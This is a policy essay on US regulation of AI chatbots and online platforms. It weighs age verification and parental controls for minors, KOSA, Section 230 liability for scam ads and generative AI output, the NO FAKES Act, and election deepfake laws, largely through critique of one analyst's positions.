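The law has since become less favorable to him. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites verify their users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require a legislature to choose the least restrictive method. If courts used that standard for chatbots, pointing to parental controls would no longer be enough to defeat an age check. Two months later, the Court let Mississippi enforce its social media law while the challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

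In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) argues that *Paxton* and other recent decisions give legislatures a strong basis for requiring accounts, age verification and parental oversight. He also argues that chatbots have much weaker First Amendment protection than social media because they respond to one user at a time and so are not a "modern public square".

In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) replies that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. That right belongs to the person reading the answer, so his argument doesn't depend on machines having rights. He also argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a model says. Thayer's distinction seems less convincing, because the First Amendment protects reading a book, which is also private.

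But *Paxton* concerned sexual material that minors have no constitutional right to see, so it is a good precedent for keeping minors away from sexual role-play with a chatbot and a weaker one for a ban that also covers conversations about grief or homework. Withrow allows for this difference by accepting age verification for adult websites as a narrow exception. The amended GUARD Act falls between these two cases. Its supporters can say it regulates a product that imitates a relationship, but a court would have to look at what the chatbot says to decide whether the chatbot is affectionate.

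### How often would an age check be wrong?

A company can verify a user's age with a document or estimate it from a face scan or behavior. Withrow says the GUARD Act barred companies from "merely estimating user age". The bill's original text ruled out relying on a user's own statement of age, but it allowed any commercially reasonable method that could reliably identify adults, so an accurate enough face scan might have qualified.

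Withrow made a better point in Rhode Island, where he argued that age estimation doesn't eliminate identity checks. Estimation is error-prone, and an adult mistaken for a minor has to prove their age with a document.

The number of people this would affect depends on how many adults and minors use the service and how often the system misjudges each group. Adults wrongly flagged as minors must supply more proof, and minors the system misses get through. The ITIF paper reports that Yoti, an age-estimation company, correctly identifies 99.3 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds, which means it misses 0.7 percent. This is the company's own figure, and ITIF doesn't give the age threshold behind it.

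On a hypothetical service with 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, 70,000 minors would get through at Yoti's rate. If we also assume that the system wrongly flags 5 percent of adults, 4.5 million adults would have to show a document or lose access, and they would make up about 31 percent of everyone flagged. If we assume 1 percent instead, the number of adults wrongly flagged falls to 900,000.

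Reducing one of these errors also increases the other. A company that fears fines can catch more 17-year-olds by flagging anyone who looks under 21 or 25, but this also flags many more young adults. Withrow expected companies to do this in Rhode Island, where the bill would have let parents sue. A penalty of $250,000 per violation would create the same incentive.

The committee's amendment probably helps more than better software would. If only a tenth of those users wanted a companion chatbot, and the mix of ages stayed the same, the 4.5 million would fall to 450,000.

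Some companies estimate users' ages even though no law requires it. OpenAI uses signals such as how old an account is and when the person uses it, and gives suspected minors a filtered version of ChatGPT. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by taking a selfie. The mistake has milder consequences than it would under the GUARD Act, because an adult who refuses the selfie can still use the filtered version.

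Age checks also put users' personal data at risk of theft. The coalition letter describes an app called TeaOnHer that left users' driver's licenses exposed, a flaw journalists found in about ten minutes. The GUARD Act requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Withrow objected to a similar arrangement in Rhode Island because a company that deletes its records may struggle to prove in court that it checked anyone's age.

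Checking age once, on the phone, would reduce the number of companies holding identity documents. Under the App Store Accountability Act, app stores would have to verify the age of every mobile user and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Withrow and Thierer opposed the bill in their June article for the R Street Institute and rejected passing such bills in exchange for preemption. A federal judge had blocked a Texas version in December 2025. ITIF prefers a setting that parents can switch on, which signals to apps and websites that the user is a child. Nobody would have to show a document, but a teenager who sets up his own phone could leave the setting off.

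### The duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act

Withrow makes a different objection to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would impose a duty of care on social media companies and other online services. In June, he and Thierer argued that platforms would have to remove anything that might conceivably cause harms as vague as "anxiety" or "depression", and that the FTC would decide what counts. He made the same argument against Vermont's bill in 2024.

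KOSA's sponsors say he has misunderstood it. Reason quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal's office saying the bill "would not censor, block, or remove any content" and that the duty covers harms companies know their own design choices cause. Senator Maria Cantwell described young people who died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat. Her example fits the sponsors' reading, because a company can make it harder for strangers to contact children without judging anyone's lawful opinions. Design is much harder to separate from speech when a recommendation system shows a depressed teenager more sad videos. Withrow and Thierer were also criticizing the version the Senate passed in 2024, and the committee approved a revised text in August 2026.

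Some on the left now share one of their fears. In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried that President Trump's FTC could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people. Withrow gave Republicans much the same warning about the FTC in 2021.

KOSA had 76 Senate cosponsors by August, according to K-12 Dive. But Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote, and Roll Call reports that the duty of care is the biggest difference between KOSA and the House package.

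### Are parental controls enough?

Supporters of stricter laws point to children who have died. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports on Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Several families have sued, including one that blames ChatGPT for a teenager's death. At the Senate committee's meeting in August, parents held up pictures of the children they had lost.

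Such cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or whether a particular child would have lived without the chatbot. Withrow acknowledges that some chatbots were "all too willing to reinforce negative inputs" from troubled young people, and even encouraged suicide. A product that does this is defective, even if it does so rarely.

Child safety groups mostly blame the way companies build their products. In *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026), CCDH welcomed the Senate committee's package because it would require safer products. The privacy group EPIC supports another bill in the package, the Youth AI Privacy Act. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) says the bill would limit manipulative design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots. Neither group's aim requires keeping children off chatbots altogether. The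 American Psychological Association, which ITIF cites, calls AI literacy an "imperative" skill for teenagers and counts understanding the risk of unhealthy emotional attachments as part of it. This view is close to Withrow's preference for education.

A ban would also have drawbacks for troubled teenagers. ITIF cites a finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice, and many live where few professionals offer it. Some teenagers would get around a ban anyway. Research that ITIF cites found that about two thirds of underage users in Australia still had access to social media after the country banned them from it.

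Withrow would rely on parents, helped by lessons in schools, better controls from companies and an educational guide from the FTC. The House included the guide in its June package. *False GUARD* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed against the GUARD Act, also warns Congress against "usurping parental rights". Some companies have added controls. According to ITIF, Meta keeps teenagers away from its AI characters unless a parent approves. But McQue found companies trying to get some of their key products exempted from state safety rules, which makes it harder to rely on their goodwill.

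The weakest part of Withrow's case is his assumption that parents will use the controls. He told Rhode Island's legislators that these controls are everywhere, but he doesn't say how many parents turn them on, either in that testimony or in his GUARD Act article. Controls don't help a child whose parents have never heard of the chatbot, and a teenager in distress may hide their use of it.

He also recognizes that some parents are part of the problem. In Rhode Island he warned that a consent requirement could cut off children in dysfunctional families from a "potentially crucial outlet". This is a good objection to the CHATBOT Act, which would require consent and could alert a parent to a child's suicidal thoughts. But the warning is hard to reconcile with his claim that parents will always know best what access their child needs. His position is consistent only if children have access by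 default and parents may restrict it. The default settings would then have to be safe for children whose parents do nothing.

Crisis rules like California's can provide part of that protection. An operator can offer a crisis line to every user who mentions suicide without checking anyone's age or asking a parent's permission, and teenagers can keep using the chatbot. Withrow's article does not discuss these rules, and few of his objections to the GUARD Act apply to them.

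## Who should answer for deepfakes, scams and other harmful content online?

Withrow thinks that the person who makes a fraudulent ad or a fake video should answer for it, and that the website displaying it generally should not. He made this argument about scams in a comment to the FTC on November 30, 2026. Most courts read the law on hosting as he does. But his position offers little to victims who can't find the offender, and his own reasoning would leave much of generative AI without legal protection.

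### The FTC's case against scam ads

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) already bars scammers from posing as a government agency or company. The law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking* that the FTC can seek civil penalties under the rule but chose not to extend it to anyone besides the imposter.

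On September 24, the FTC (2026) asked whether it should now address platforms' role in online scams. Its notice invites comments but does not propose a text. The agency is mainly worried about ad optimization, in which software learns who is likely to respond to an ad and shows it to more people like them, which helps scammers find victims. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's complaint that platforms profit from this "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the complaint that they "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

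The economic argument is sound. Suppose one ad in 1,000 is a scam that takes $5,000 from its victims, and a check that would catch it costs $1 per ad. Checking all 1,000 ads costs $1,000 and prevents $5,000 in losses. But a platform that owes the victims nothing has little financial reason to pay for the check, and it would lose a customer by catching the scammer. Liability would give it a reason to pay, but would also make platforms reject some honest advertisers. Blocking 20 honest ads worth $200 each would wipe out the $4,000 net gain.

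Withrow (2026), in *R Street Institute Comments to FTC on ANPRM Impersonation*, agrees that impersonation scammers steal billions of dollars a year and that the FTC should pursue them. He objects to making platforms liable when criminals misuse their advertising tools, because the platforms never intended the harm. He also opposes holding platforms liable for sham LinkedIn or Facebook profiles that make a scammer look credible.

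### Does Section 230 protect recommendations?

Withrow's legal argument starts from Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. Under its main sentence, nobody may treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of someone else's information. You can sue a newspaper for printing a defamatory letter, but you generally can't sue Facebook for hosting a defamatory post, even if you warned the company about it. The protection does not cover content the service helped to create, and it leaves federal criminal law and intellectual property law in place.

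The FTC's notice describes the protection as covering "merely hosting third-party content". Withrow replies that it also covers how a platform selects and arranges content, quoting the law's words "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Those words come from the law's definition of the services it covers, so they support him less directly than he suggests. Still, it would be odd for Congress to list picking content among the things a protected service does and then remove the protection whenever the service did it.

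The FTC relies heavily on *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 decision by the Third Circuit federal appeals court. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court let her mother's lawsuit proceed because it considered the recommendation TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

The Third Circuit based this on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same summer about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court had said that platforms express themselves when they compile and arrange other people's posts. Withrow calls the Third Circuit's reading "bizarre" because *Moody* did not interpret Section 230. In his view, *Moody* strengthened platforms' First Amendment right to make editorial choices, and Section 230 makes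 that right usable in practice by ending lawsuits before a company has to pay for years of litigation.

TechFreedom, a think tank that also filed comments against the proposal, adds in *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* that publishing has always included recommending. If so, a platform that recommends a post is acting as a publisher, and Section 230 protects it from liability in that role. TechFreedom says all but one of the appellate decisions go against the FTC's theory. The Fourth Circuit reaffirmed the majority view in February 2025, after *Moody*, in a case about Facebook's recommendations and the 2015 church shooting in Charleston. In July 2025, a New York appeals court went further in lawsuits over the Buffalo supermarket shooting, reasoning that if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them anyway.

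That reasoning works less well for scam ads. *Moody* left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and ad optimization may work much like that. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, as the law professor Ramsey (2024) told a Senate committee. Withrow's case against the FTC therefore depends mostly on Section 230, which Congress can amend but the FTC can't change by writing a rule. He will probably win this argument in most courts unless the Supreme Court sides with the Third Circuit. The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

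TechFreedom also predicts that even the biggest platforms would "go under" if people could sue them over recommendations. This is more plausible if the rule covers every post than if it covers only paid ads, because a platform has a contract with each advertiser and can review an ad before showing it.

### When the platform's software writes the words

Withrow would protect ad platforms that "merely facilitate the display of ads rather than assist in creating them". He is not known to have said whether Section 230 covers generative AI, but this distinction has fairly clear implications for that question because generative AI can help create content.

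Suppose a user uploads a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe. The video site only hosts it, so Section 230 protects the site and the mayor has to sue the user. The same is true if the user made the video with AI, unless the site supplied the AI tool.

Suppose a scammer types "Claim your refund" into a platform's ad tool, and the tool rewrites this as "The IRS owes you $1,400". The platform's software has added the impersonation, so by Withrow's own test the platform has helped create the ad and should lose its protection. If the scammer had written the IRS claim and the tool had only shortened it, the platform would probably keep its protection, because courts generally ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content illegal. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise warns in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that using generative AI to enhance or revise content may fall outside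 Section 230.

A real dispute of this kind began when scam ads on Facebook used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. In 2024, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his lawsuit against Meta because the two sides disagreed about whether Meta's ad software had helped produce the ads. Large platforms now offer to write and illustrate ads for advertisers, so Withrow's distinction could give the FTC much of what it wants without *Anderson*.

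A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a local doctor is harder to defend under Section 230 because nobody else supplied the false claim. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote the law, said that it does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT create content by definition. But a user who tells a chatbot to write up a false accusation has supplied the falsehood. The legal scholar Jess Miers, quoted in Reason, thinks this mixed authorship will eventually require a new immunity written for generative AI.

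The R Street Institute wants Section 230's protections to remain available to AI companies. In December 2023, it signed a coalition letter opposing a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have denied them those protections (R Street Institute, 2023). Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*, predicted that frivolous claims could "decimate" small AI firms and open-source developers. Neither text gives Withrow's own view, and his comment to the FTC suggests he favors less protection than his colleagues do.

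Written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee argues that Section 230 should not cover AI output at all. It says that with Section 230, Congress decided who would govern a young industry before anyone understood that industry, and that the results proved nearly impossible to correct later. It warns that Congress would repeat the error by freezing state AI laws without passing its own.

A company can still win a lawsuit without Section 230. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. Walters also could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. The case took almost two years, which supports Thierer's point about cost, although OpenAI could afford it. That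 same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to continue, saying she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled without a final ruling.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could sue anyone who makes an unauthorized replica and any platform that knowingly hosts one. Platforms would have to remove a replica after a complaint. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Cruz blocked Senator Blackburn's attempt to pass it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

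In their June article for the R Street Institute on the preemption deal, Withrow and Thierer objected that the bill creates a new intellectual property right and defines a "digital replica" far too broadly. Section 230 doesn't block intellectual property claims, so the new right would open platforms to lawsuits that they can now get dismissed. They also expect people to abuse the takedown system to target satire, political cartoons and historical portrayals.

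They also said the bill gives "little recourse" to a person whose post disappears. This is too strong for the version the committee approved a week later. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that under it, the person can file a counter-notice, and the platform must restore the post unless the complainant sues within 14 days. But a joke about an election may no longer be timely after two weeks. Anyone who knowingly files a false counter-notice also faces a penalty of at least $25,000, which might frighten an honest amateur who isn't sure how a court would classify the post.

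The penalties would also lead most companies to delete a doubtful video rather than risk liability. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, says a platform could owe up to $750,000 per work for failing to comply, compared with $25,000 if it acted in good faith. The bill exempts news, parody and criticism, but the Cato Institute (2026) objects that the list is closed and that conditions such as "bona fide" encourage people to argue that satire they dislike was made in bad faith. The free-speech group FIRE objected that an earlier version could make open-source developers liable because it covered tools "primarily designed" to make replicas.

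Supporters of the bill have a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough. In a hearing transcript from Tech Policy Press, a sponsor says that many state laws on a person's likeness focus on celebrities and leave ordinary people without a remedy. According to a commentary from George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School, critics who list the lawsuits victims can already bring miss the bill's main purpose, which is to get the replica removed.

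The bill might still serve those victims badly. EFF points out that people can sign away a property right, and expects studios and record labels to demand this in their contracts. Rothman (2025) raised a similar concern in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, that people could lose control of their own replicas.

Congress has already taken a narrower approach to sexual images with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part III* notes that the FTC enforces the removal duty. Moderators can usually recognize such an image more easily than they can judge whether a fake speech is satire, but a system that rewards quick removal can still lead platforms to remove lawful material.

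### Election deepfakes

More than two dozen states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Most apply only for a set period before the vote, and they either ban the material or require a label. Some restrict the person who distributes the deepfake, while others put duties on the platform.

In 2024, California passed two laws against deceptive election content. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who knowingly distributed materially deceptive election content, generally within 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls challenged the laws after he made a parody campaign ad in which a voice imitating Kamala Harris mocked her qualifications. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video, and Kohls said a label that size would fill his whole screen.

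In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025. He held that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, because a state can't make platforms answer for what their users post. He struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content when the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging people to answer false speech. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota had declined to block that state's criminal ban on election deepfakes, which Kohls had also challenged, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. She found that Kohls's labeled parodies probably fell outside the ban and that his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue.

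The California ruling supports Withrow and Thierer's worry about satire. But Kohls's video was an obvious joke, and a convincing fake released the night before an election leaves no time for a reply. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under rules against falsified caller ID. A state jury later acquitted him of voter suppression.

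### Can existing law reach the offender?

Unlike Kramer, an American who admitted what he had done, many scammers are abroad and use false names. Although fraud law plainly prohibits their scams, victims have little chance of repayment. A victim can sue an unknown defendant and ask a court to make the platform reveal the account holder, but the records may lead to a stolen credit card. Even if the victim identifies the scammer and wins, a foreign court may not enforce the judgment, and the money is usually gone.

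Another gap in defamation law is that it requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A recording that uses a cloned voice to promote a fake investment may contain nothing bad about the person whose voice was cloned.

Withrow's advice to pursue the people who create fraudulent ads is least useful against professional criminals overseas. The platform is often the only company an American court can reach, and it took the scammer's money. This is a good reason to give it some duty, though not necessarily to make it liable for every bad ad.

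Withrow leaves some room for a rule against aiding scammers, but he asks that any such rule define specifically which practices, "if any", would count. The FTC could ask Congress to require platforms to verify who is buying an ad and to stop selling to an advertiser after credible evidence of fraud. His privacy objection to age checks has much less force against a business paying to reach the public, and checking a buyer's identity doesn't require the platform to judge anyone's opinions. Some criminals would get through with stolen documents or front companies, but they would have to pay for a new identity each time a platform caught them.
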